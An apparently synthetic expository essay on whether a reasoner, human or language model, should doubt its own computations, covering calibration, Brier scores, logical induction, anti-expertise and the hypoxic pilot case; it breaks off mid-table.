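# Should a reasoning system doubt its own computations, and by how much

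## What it is to doubt one's own computation

Epistemic self-doubt is doubt about one's own ability to reach true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares Socrates and Descartes. Socrates was sure that he did not know what virtue was, but he still trusted questioning as a way to find out. Descartes questioned the source of his beliefs by looking for reasons to distrust sense perception as a whole, which put every belief based on it in doubt at once.

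Doubt about a computation lies somewhere between the two. A computation here means any reasoning that reaches its result in steps, whether a person, a program or a language model does it. Someone who doubts a computation doubts a process, as Descartes did, but usually only one run of it, such as a particular sum or a forty-line proof finished late at night.

### Inputs, method and execution

Suppose a nurse calculates a dose of medicine for a child by multiplying the weight on the chart, 12 kg, by the dosing rule, 15 mg per kilogram. The result can be wrong because the weight on the chart is wrong, or because the rule does not suit this drug or this child. It can also be wrong when the weight and the rule are both right, if the nurse writes 1,800 mg instead of 180 mg.

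These are doubts about the inputs, the method and the execution, and researchers who study error make similar distinctions. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko 2008), a review of research on human error for people who build spreadsheets, follows the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason in distinguishing mistakes, where the intention is wrong, from slips and lapses, where the intention is right but badly carried out. Panko adds bad input data as a separate source of error. These distinctions matter in practice because people catch these errors at very different rates. By Panko's rough figures, people checking spreadsheets find 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall design.

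Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, divide the matter a little differently, because they are concerned with scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An argument for such an estimate can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. (Wrong inputs count, for them, as a fault in the model.) The chance that the whole argument is sound is then a product:

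P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The last factor doesn't depend on the other two, because a calculation can be done correctly even if it was the wrong one to do. Suppose the three factors are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. The probability that the argument is sound is then their product, about 0.85. Even if the calculation were certain to be correct, that probability would rise only to 0.94.

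Ord and his co-authors found no reliable statistics on how often people make errors of execution in scientific papers, so they turned to hospitals. Studies of drug charts there imply that about 1% to 2% of administrations involve a wrong dose, even though staff have every reason to get it right. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but their error rate is unlikely to be many orders of magnitude lower. Ord and colleagues conclude that one error per 1,000 simple calculations "does not seem unreasonable". Computers can also miscalculate. A fault in Intel's Pentium chip, discovered in the 1990s, made millions of processors divide certain numbers wrongly.

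Whether an error counts as bad input or bad execution depends on what one counts as part of the reasoner. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin produced figures in Imperial units, while NASA's software expected metric ones. This was a bad input to NASA's software, but for the project as a whole it was a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. Similarly, in any long computation, a mistake at step 12 becomes a bad input to step 13.

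Execution is the main subject from here on. It differs from the other two because a reasoner who has slipped already has everything needed for the right answer. Neither more data nor a better rule would have helped the nurse who misplaced a zero.

### Credence, and evidence of two orders

We can express how much doubt a result deserves using credence, philosophers' term for a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, that person should find it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

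The betting picture also shows why credences should obey the rules of probability. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on the denial. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so the person is certain to lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. The same pricing applies to results of calculation. The nurse can ask what a ticket on "the correct dose is 180 mg" is worth, even though the answer was settled before anyone calculated it.

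Two kinds of evidence bear on how confident a reasoner should be in an answer. First-order evidence bears directly on the question being answered. Higher-order evidence is about how well the reasoner has handled, or can handle, that evidence. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that the doctor has not slept for 36 hours. The symptoms and laboratory tests are first-order evidence, and the lack of sleep is higher-order evidence. The lack of sleep has no bearing on whether the patient has an embolism, but it seems a good reason to look at the tests again or ask for a second opinion. The same is true of a pilot who has just calculated that there is enough fuel and then notices that the plane is at an altitude where thin air impairs judgment.

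According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, tiredness, drugs and bias can all supply higher-order evidence, as can learning that an equally well-informed person reached a different answer. Most of this evidence is personal in a way that ordinary evidence is not. A doctor who has missed a night's sleep has reason to doubt her diagnosis, but her tiredness gives no such reason to a rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests. The evidence also varies greatly in strength. Someone warned by a trusted friend that their coffee has been drugged should recheck whatever they have just concluded, but the same warning from a smirking, known practical joker may not require any rechecking.

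### Calibration and the Brier score

A credence in a single claim is hard to test because the claim is either true or false, but many credences are easier to test together. A reasoner is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. This treats the reasoner as a measuring instrument, whose readings deserve as much trust as their past accuracy supports.

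Weather forecasters were among the first to keep records of their stated probabilities and the outcomes. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) grouped 85 forecasts by their stated probability of rain and compared that probability with how often it rained in each group.

| Stated probability of rain | Share of cases in which it rained |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
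| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

The forecaster had some skill, because rain became more common as the stated probability rose. But when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier remarked that such a forecaster should adjust the scale. Going by the table, a forecast of 90% should be read as 50%. Such overconfidence is common in people, including eyewitnesses to crimes, but it is not inevitable. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported from forecasting programmes in the United States that forecasters can state probabilities that match how often the events occur.

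Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Brier's paper also introduced a score that penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. In its usual modern form, the Brier score of one claim is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score for a set of claims is the average, and lower is better.

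Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of three claims, and two turn out true and one false. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each true claim and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for the false one, which accounts for most of the total of 0.83. The average is 0.83 ÷ 3, or about 0.28. If the reasoner had assigned 0.7 to all three, the average would have been 0.67 ÷ 3, or about 0.22.

Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten days. On today's scale, which halves Brier's original numbers, the forecaster scored 0.095, where lower is better. Saying "30%" every day would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster did better by telling rainy days from dry ones.

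Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by stating something other than what they believed. The squared gap has this property. Suppose a reasoner is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind. Stating 0.8 each time gives an average score of 0.16, stating 0.95 gives about 0.18, and stating complete certainty gives 0.20. Stating 0.6 also gives 0.20. The score therefore gets worse when a reasoner doubts too much as well as when it doubts too little.

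### How a language model produces an answer

Much of the recent evidence about long computations comes from language models, and the way they work gives self-doubt a particular shape. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

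P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Everything to the right of a bar is information available to the model at that point, and after the first token this includes its own output. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and then add 92. After "17 × 24 =" it might give probability 0.97 to the correct "408" and 0.02 to "398", so it would sample 398 in about one run in fifty. It may then add correctly, 398 + 92 = 490, although the right answer is 500. The wrong product has become first-order evidence for the rest of the calculation, and the text doesn't record how low a probability the model gave it.

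Because the software draws tokens at random, a second run on the same question can take a different path. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, runs often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

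The texts differed because computers round as they add, which can make the result depend slightly on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it typically returns 0 instead of 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add. Occasionally the small difference changes which token is most probable, and the texts diverge from there. When the Thinking Machines researchers substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Fixing the order makes a model repeatable but not necessarily reliable, because a run that makes a mistake at the twelfth step will now make it every time.

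A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, which takes extra computation. Writing out the steps lets the model break a hard problem into easier ones and reuse earlier results. It also means that the model relies on its own earlier work over a longer stretch of text.

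### A problem of 100 steps

Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The inputs are correct and the method is sound, so the only doubt is whether the reasoner, a person or a language model, carries out the steps correctly. It does each step correctly with probability 0.995, its step accuracy, given that everything before that step is correct. Any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, because no later error cancels it and nobody corrects it.

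A step accuracy of 0.995 is good by human standards. Panko puts people's accuracy at 99.5% to 99.8% for mechanical actions such as typing, and at 95% to 98% for more demanding units of work, such as writing a sentence or a line of code. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, found that their step accuracy changes over a long run and that they may correct their own mistakes. The example leaves out these complications to keep the arithmetic simple.

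Suppose a reasoner has reached an answer in 100 written steps, none of which looks wrong. Its credence in the answer might be close to 1, because the steps as written lead to this answer and no other. It might be 0.995, because that is how reliable the reasoner is at each step. Or it might be lower still, because the reasoner had 100 chances to make a mistake. The written steps are first-order evidence, and the reliability figure of 0.995 is higher-order evidence. The reasoner has to choose a single credence that takes both into account.

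That leaves two questions. The more basic one is whether a reasoner should doubt itself at all. It has to use its own judgment to conclude that its judgment is unreliable, which seems close to incoherent. And if the 100 steps are in fact correct, they establish the answer however error-prone the reasoner is, so it is not obvious that its past mistakes should count against the answer. The other question is how much it should doubt itself. Admitting that it "could be wrong" doesn't settle whether it should pay $99 for the ticket or $50.

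## Whether self-doubt is coherent

A reasoner is perfectly coherent if its credences obey every rule of probability. There are two well-known arguments that such a reasoner cannot doubt its own computations, one based on what the rules imply about mathematics and the other on what they imply about a reasoner that knows its own mind.

### Certainty about every sum

Logical omniscience is the assumption, built into standard probability theory, that a reasoner is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. It leads to a short argument against doubting a correct sum:

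1. A rational reasoner's credences obey the axioms of probability.
2. The axioms give probability 1 to every mathematical truth.
3. "17 × 24 + 92 = 500" is a mathematical truth.
4. So a rational reasoner has credence 1 in it, and a credence of 0.95 is irrational.

The second premise follows from a rule that hardly anyone would question: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every mathematical possibility, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner that obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it probability 0, so a credence of 10% is wrong whether the claim is true or false.

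The remaining premise, the first, is usually defended with the betting argument, in which the prices that a person put on a claim and its denial guaranteed a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in a correct sum also faces a certain loss, because they would sell for $95 a ticket that is bound to pay $100. But a bookie has to know the answer to the sum to exploit this, while the bookie in the earlier case only had to notice that the two prices added up to more than $100. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that the traditional standard counts a reasoner as irrational whenever a bookie knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Losing money to someone better informed doesn't show that one's own opinions conflict.

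The standard is also useless as advice, because a reasoner that cannot tell its correct sums from its incorrect ones can't be certain of only the correct ones. If it is certain of all its results, its credences are less accurate than if it allows for error. For a reasoner that is right on 95% of sums, complete certainty gives an average Brier score of 0.05, while a credence of 0.95 in each result gives 0.0475 (lower is better).

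Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in his 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012). He considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking instead requires people to be certain only of what they know to be true. Until they have worked out the digit, all ten possibilities are open to them, and they can spread their credence across them.

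The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and later called a probability that changes through thinking alone a "dynamic probability". A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes learns nothing new about where the pieces stand, but may go from 50% to 90% confident of winning. In a 1983 essay, Garber also argued that one can relax logical omniscience without giving up coherence. He treats a statement such as "A implies B" as a claim that the reasoner can be unsure of and later discover to be true.

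These proposals allow doubt about mathematics but don't determine how much. Hacking's rule allows a credence of 10% in each digit, but also 91% in 7 and 1% in each of the others. The proposals also fit an uncomputed digit better than a computed one. The nurse who worked out 180 mg did the calculation correctly. If that is enough for knowledge, Hacking's rule requires certainty. If it isn't, because the nurse could easily have made a mistake, the rule permits doubt but doesn't specify how much.

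### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction gives numerical probabilities. It replaces the all-knowing bookie of the Dutch book argument with bookies who have limited computing time.

The theory treats credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slow, reliable process proves theorems and adds them to a public list. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

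Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every way the open questions could turn out that is consistent with the list so far.

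Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, it pays 50 cents for each share that is certainly worth $1, so its profit grows forever. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit in this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists and gave a program for it. The program works out in advance what the traders would do at different prices. A trader's orders may not jump as prices change, so a trader that would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 would do neither at some price in between. The program combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and posts prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

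Suppose the market prices a series of claims that particular digits of pi are 7, each digit so far out that nobody can compute it by the day its claim is priced. If each claim is priced at 15 cents and one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader that sells 1,000 shares collects $150 and eventually pays out about $100. It can repeat this indefinitely, provided it waits for old claims to be settled before taking on too many new ones, so the price can't stay at 15 cents. At 5 cents a buyer would profit in the same way, and at 10 cents neither buying nor selling is profitable.

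By the theorem behind this example, the prices approach 10 cents if no efficient method, including one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits that are more likely than the rest to be 7. Each price moves to $1 or $0 once the proof process settles the digit.

The same theorem applies if we replace the digits with the answers of a fallible calculator. Suppose a quick program answers calculations that are too long to check at the time, and 95% of its answers are correct, with no efficient way to tell which. The price of "this answer is correct" then approaches 95 cents. Most of these claims are mathematical truths, yet the inductor assigns them a probability of about 0.95 without being exploitable. The first premise of the omniscience argument is therefore too strong for a reasoner with limited time.

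### What the market guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. Among the claims to which a logical inductor assigns a probability near 80%, if the share that are true converges, it converges to 80%. If the share doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, though it may be far from 80% in between.

The exception matters for any reasoner whose mistakes come in groups, because a single unlucky guess can produce a poor record over a long run of related questions. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each batch are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each claim a credence of 0.5. But after a batch of a billion true claims, its record looks terrible, since nearly every claim it gave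 a credence of 0.5 has turned out true.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but the theorems put no useful bound on when that day comes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm gives no assurance about a particular 100-step problem that a reasoner has to solve within a few hours.

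The theory also assumes that the list of theorems is correct. A logical inductor can be unsure what will appear on the list, but its standard of success doesn't allow for errors in the process that adds the theorems. To represent doubt about a calculation, one has to treat the calculator as something whose answers the inductor predicts, as in the example of the quick program. Whether a system can coherently doubt itself is a separate question.

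### Believing that one is wrong

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or do not believe it and it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument that a consistent person who knows their own beliefs can't believe that they are an anti-expert. Suppose a reasoner believes that the answer is 500 and knows that it believes this. If it also believed it was an anti-expert about this claim, it would have to believe that the answer is not 500, which contradicts its first belief. A similar conflict arises if it knows that it does not believe the answer is 500.

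Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, prove bounds of this kind for degrees of confidence. Let q be "the answer is 500", and suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.992 in q. Could it also give 5% to the claim "I am over 99% confident of q, and q is false"? A claim with two parts is never more probable than either part, so:

P(I am over 99% confident of q, and q is false) ≤ P(q is false) = 0.008

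If the reasoner gave the combined claim a probability of 5%, it would have to give at least 5% to q being false, and so at most 95% to q being true. But it is over 99% confident that q is true, which is a contradiction.

This calculation needs no premise about self-knowledge. That premise matters for the opposite error, having a credence below 1% in something true. If the reasoner with a credence of 0.992 thinks there is a 2% chance that its credence is actually below 1%, it can coherently assign a probability of up to 2.8% to being badly wrong in either direction. To reach 5%, it would have to be even less sure of its own credence.

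The result still allows self-doubt. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in its answer can coherently give 0.4 to "I favour this answer and it is wrong". Coherence requires only that its doubt about the answer equal one minus its credence, so it could not give 0.4 to that statement while remaining 99% confident in the answer.

Egan and Elga distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. A reasoner who knows that their first impressions on yes-or-no questions are right only 20% of the time can reverse them and be right 80% of the time. If the impressions are right half the time, they are worthless, because reversing them doesn't improve accuracy.

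Reversing a belief doesn't help when the evidence of error applies to whatever the reasoner ends up believing. In one example, a device makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. A neurologist who has watched it work on hundreds of people now has it attached to her own head. If she concludes that her brain is in the state, she has reason to think it isn't, and if she changes her mind, she has reason to change it back. Egan and Elga advise staying coherent and not believing that one is an anti-expert. Several philosophers reply that evidence like the neurologist's could be so strong that she ought to believe she is one, even if that makes her beliefs incoherent.

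Sorensen and Richard Jeffrey have argued that a person may rationally discount evidence that she is an anti-expert, however strong it looks. *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* describes a case where this response is unavailable, because the person can work out by reasoning alone that she is an anti-expert, and so has no empirical evidence to discount.

Logical inductors face a problem of that type. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy it, while at 60 cents it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, prove that the price approaches 50 cents, so closely that the inductor is unsure which side of the threshold it is on. An inductor's estimates of its own prices become more accurate over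 time but never exact, and the remaining uncertainty lets it avoid the contradiction that a reasoner with perfect knowledge of its own credences would face.

In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) objects to Egan and Elga with cases in which real people become more rational by believing they are anti-experts. These cases are compatible with the bounds, which constrain the credences of a coherent reasoner. The bounds don't show that an incoherent person would become more coherent by refusing to believe they are an anti-expert.

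### Deferring to one's own opinion

Another way to express self-doubt is to ask what a reasoner should think on learning what its own credence is. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

Here P₀ is the reasoner's credence now and P₁ is its credence at some later time. If the reasoner supposes that tomorrow it will be 80% confident of q, then on that supposition it should be 80% confident of q today. The principle has exceptions. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would change his opinions, and he was right not to defer to those future opinions.

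The same-time version, which Christensen calls Self-Respect, replaces P₁ with P₀:

P₀(q | P₀(q) = x) = x

Self-Respect is harder to reject. If a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in q and is certain that it has this credence, then supposing that it does adds no information, and its credence in q on that supposition is still 0.9. So any coherent reasoner with perfect knowledge of its credences satisfies Self-Respect. But the sleepless doctor seems right to violate it when she notices that she is 90% confident of an embolism and thinks the right figure is lower.

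Logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of Reflection. Garrabrant and colleagues first show that an inductor does not expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. This is not enough for it to trust its future probabilities. An inductor with only this property could give a claim a probability of 50% while being certain that its later probability will be 0% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false, since the average would still be 50%. A stronger theorem rules this out by showing that, roughly, if an inductor conditions on its later probability for a claim being above 80%, its current probability for that claim is at least about 80%.

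The "roughly" is essential because exact knowledge of the later price would bring back the paradoxical sentence. Formal proof systems face a stricter limit. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system can't prove that it will never prove a contradiction, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true. Logical inductors show that a reasoner can trust its own future judgment without paradox if the trust comes in degrees. But their later prices deserve trust because they rest on more computation. They have no counterpart to the Sirens or a sleepless night, which can make a sailor's or a doctor's later judgment worse than the earlier one.

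### Roush's trilemma

If a coherent reasoner that knows its own credences can't think them too high, it is unclear how evidence of unreliability could lead it to lower them. Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt, argues that the reasoner has three bad options. It can attribute unreliability to itself and revise its credences for that reason, but then it is incoherent. It can stay coherent by attributing no unreliability to itself and revise anyway, but then it has no reason to revise. Or it can stay coherent and not revise, but then it ignores the evidence.

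Roush develops the problem with an example from Egan and Elga. A teacher who is 99% confident that a student is called Sarah gets evidence that his memory is declining, and lowers his credence to 90%. He then hears someone call the student Kate. Suppose that this is ten times as likely if her name isn't Sarah. His credence in "Sarah" falls to about 47%, whereas it would have fallen only to about 91% if he had ignored the news about his memory. Roush accepts that the earlier doubt makes him respond more strongly to the new evidence. But she objects that the calculation starts from 90% and so doesn't explain how he could rationally get there from 99%.

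Egan and Elga answer that he should believe he has been an anti-expert, which is a belief about his past self. Roush objects that finding fault only with his past self gives him no reason to change what he thinks now. In many cases he does have a reason, because he inherited his present opinion from that past self.

The doctor's case shows how this can work without her becoming incoherent at any point. Before anyone mentions her lack of sleep, she thinks there is a 1% chance that she is seriously impaired. Her credence in her diagnosis is 0.70 conditional on being impaired and 0.993 conditional on not being impaired, so her overall credence is 0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.993, or just over 0.99. When she learns that she is impaired, it drops to 0.70. She now thinks her earlier confidence was too high and that her diagnosis has a 0.30 chance of being wrong, which is consistent with her credence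 of 0.70 that it is right.

This reply works only if the doctor already had some view, at least implicitly, of how much impairment would matter, so it doesn't cover someone who had never considered the possibility. It also depends on rejecting logical omniscience. If the conclusion is a correct sum, a logically omniscient reasoner gives it probability 1 even when impaired, so learning of the impairment changes nothing.

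### Doubting a whole class of conclusions

A reasoner might instead doubt its conclusions in general without lowering its confidence in any particular one. Suppose it holds 100 conclusions with a credence of 0.99 in each. It can coherently expect one of them to be false. If their errors are independent, it should assign a probability of about 63% to at least one being false.

But this doesn't justify any additional doubt. A reasoner with 99% credence in each of 100 conclusions should expect one of them to be false, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. If it expects five to be false, it has to lower its credence in at least some of them. Doubt about past conclusions is less constrained, because the reasoner may no longer hold them. It can accept that 5% of its earlier answers were wrong and still be 99% confident of a new one, provided it has some reason to think the new one is more likely to be right than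 the others were.

A result by the statistician Philip Dawid seems to rule out learning from such a record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Dawid showed in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who makes predictions one after another must not revise because of a finite record of poor calibration, however bad. Such a forecaster is already certain of being calibrated in the long run, and so must attribute a bad record to luck. Brier's overconfident rain forecaster would therefore have to keep forecasting as before.

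That is a good reason to doubt that perfect coherence is the right standard for a fallible forecaster. A logical inductor does adjust to its record. If its 90-cent shares kept paying out only half the time, a trader could grow rich by selling them, so the prices would have to change. Roush avoids Dawid's result differently, by expressing reliability as an objective probability, which can differ from the reasoner's own credences without contradiction.

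### Revising until the conflict is gone

Defenders of Self-Respect have a simpler proposal. A reasoner that thinks its credence is too high should revise that credence until it reaches one it approves of. If it is 99% confident but decides that 60% would be right, it can move to 60%, and the conflict disappears.

Roush finds two faults in this. First, if the state of self-doubt is itself irrational, the reasoner has to pass through irrationality to become rational. Yet it would seem irrational for the sleepless doctor not to doubt. Second, the standard rule for revising credences doesn't guarantee that the reasoner will approve of its new credence. Its views about what to think when it is 99% confident don't determine what it should think when it is 60% confident. In the neurologist's case, the switching between belief and disbelief never ends.

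The proposal is still a reasonable description of where a reasoner should end up. People are never perfectly coherent anyway, so a short period of conflict on the way there is only a minor problem for them.

### Reading back an earlier run

Computer systems can often keep records of their past work that people cannot. For example, a language model can be given the full text of an earlier run, including every written step, and judge it in a new run. Suppose the earlier run ended with the answer 500 and a stated confidence of over 99%. The new run may give that answer a credence of 70%, and so give 30% to the claim that the earlier run was over 99% confident and wrong. This is coherent because the confidence and the doubt belong to different runs. Egan and Elga's bound would apply only if the new run adopted the earlier run's confidence as its own.

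Such a system can therefore coherently doubt its past self. Roush's objection no longer applies, because the new run has not yet formed an opinion that it would need a reason to abandon. The earlier answer is one more piece of evidence, like a colleague's answer. The paradox of the self-referring sentence can't arise either, because a finished run can't change in response to what a later run concludes about it.

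Doubt about a class of conclusions is also easier to hold coherently. An operator can run the same system on thousands of questions with known answers and give a new run the resulting error rate. The new run can account for that rate before it settles on a credence, so it never has to hold a credence it thinks is too high.

Revision within a single run is more like the human case, because at step 60 of a chain of thought the model can re-examine what it concluded at step 12. But steps 13 to 59 may all depend on that conclusion, and the model uses them as evidence when it re-examines it. A new run given only the question avoids this problem, but it has the same training and may make the same mistake. Whichever run produces the final verdict, its doubt about that verdict is again limited to one minus its credence.

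## Whether doubt about reasoning should change the conclusion

A coherent reasoner can give a correct result a credence below 1, but it doesn't follow that a warning about its reliability should lower its confidence, especially if its reasoning was correct. Philosophers have debated this mainly through the example of a pilot.

### The pilot's calculation

*Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) discusses an early version of the example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a later one with numbers. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that the readings on her gauges, dials and maps strongly support one answer or the other. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning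 while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing this kind of calculation at this altitude are right only 50% of the time.

Suppose the tank holds 900 litres, the engine burns 150 litres an hour and the flight takes five hours. Aisha needs 750 litres, which leaves 150 to spare. Her altitude doesn't change this arithmetic, yet it would be reckless to set off across the Pacific as if she had never seen the warning. Elga thinks it would be unreasonable for the pilot to stay confident even if the thin air hasn't affected her and her calculation was flawless.

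The encyclopedia sets out the conflict as an argument:

1. Aisha's first-order evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. After the warning, her total evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So after the warning, rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. After the warning, rationality requires her to suspend judgment about whether she has enough.
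6. So rationality requires Aisha to violate one of its own requirements.

The second premise holds because new information can't undo an entailment. If the tank holds 900 litres and the flight takes 750, there is enough fuel whatever else is true, even if Aisha made a mistake in the calculation. The third premise resembles logical omniscience, which is too demanding for a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out the answer. That objection doesn't apply to Aisha, who has worked it out. The fifth premise is the common-sense verdict on the case.

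Nor does the conflict depend on entailment. Christensen argues that it also arises when the evidence only makes the conclusion probable.

### Why the warning is not like a red light

Evidence often loses its force when we learn more, and Aisha's case seems at first to be just an example of this. Suppose half the walls in a building are red. In white light, red walls look red 95% of the time and other walls look red 5% of the time, so a wall that looks red is red with probability 0.95. If we then learn that a red lamp is making every wall look red, the probability drops back to 0.5. Epistemologists call this information an undercutting defeater. It breaks the connection between how the wall looks and what colour it is, without suggesting that the wall is some other colour.

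Smithies argues in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence* that the warning about hypoxia doesn't weaken Aisha's evidence for her conclusion. The lamp changes how probable it is that the wall is red, given how it looks, but the probability that 900 litres is enough for a 750-litre flight is 1 with or without hypoxia. Hypoxia also doesn't make the gauges less trustworthy, because it impairs Aisha's ability to calculate, not her eyesight.

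The philosopher Richard Feldman points out another difference. Someone who learns about the lamp can still think that looking red is usually good evidence of being red, and that they responded sensibly to it before they knew, whereas Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. Joshua DiPaolo has also observed that the warning about hypoxia applies whatever she concluded. It would have cast just as much doubt on the answer "not enough fuel", while learning about a red lamp gives no reason to doubt that a wall is *not* red.

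Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield add that such warnings are predictably misleading for an ideal thinker. Suppose the readings support the right answer to degree 0.99, and an ideal thinker always sees which answer that is. If she keeps a credence of 0.99 after the warning, her expected Brier score is about 0.01. If she drops to 0.5, it is 0.25, which is much worse. She can therefore foresee before take-off that heeding a warning would make her less accurate, whereas more evidence normally makes such a thinker more accurate on average. Pilots who really do get half their answers wrong would do better to drop to 0.5, because they would score 0.25 instead of the roughly 0.49 they would score if they stayed 99% confident.

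Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) traces the problem to the ideal thinker's starting point. She knew before take-off what every possible set of readings would support, so the state of her brain in the air was irrelevant. An ordinary pilot has to calculate what the readings support, and could treat her own reasoning as an instrument. She would start at 50% confidence that the readings support "enough fuel", become more confident when her reasoning gives that answer, and return to 50% when she learns that her reasoning is no better than chance.

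Schoenfield shows that this can't be an account of what is rational. If it is rational to be 50% confident that the readings support "enough fuel", it is also rational to be 50% confident of having enough fuel, given the readings. But then the readings alone support neither answer, which contradicts the description of the case. She suggests instead that people have two kinds of opinion, one they would give within a few seconds and one they would reach after careful reflection. When giving the quick opinion, a person defers to the reflective one as they would to an expert's, but stops on learning that a lack of oxygen would impair their reflection. This explains why a reasoner that has to calculate should lose confidence, much as the sleepless doctor did. The explanation doesn't extend to an ideal thinker, and Schoenfield doesn't claim that it does.

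If the warning leaves the support for the conclusion as strong as before, there are three ways for Aisha to respond.

| Position | "I have enough fuel" | "My evidence supports this" |
|---|---|---|
| Level-splitting | Stays confident | Becomes doubtful |
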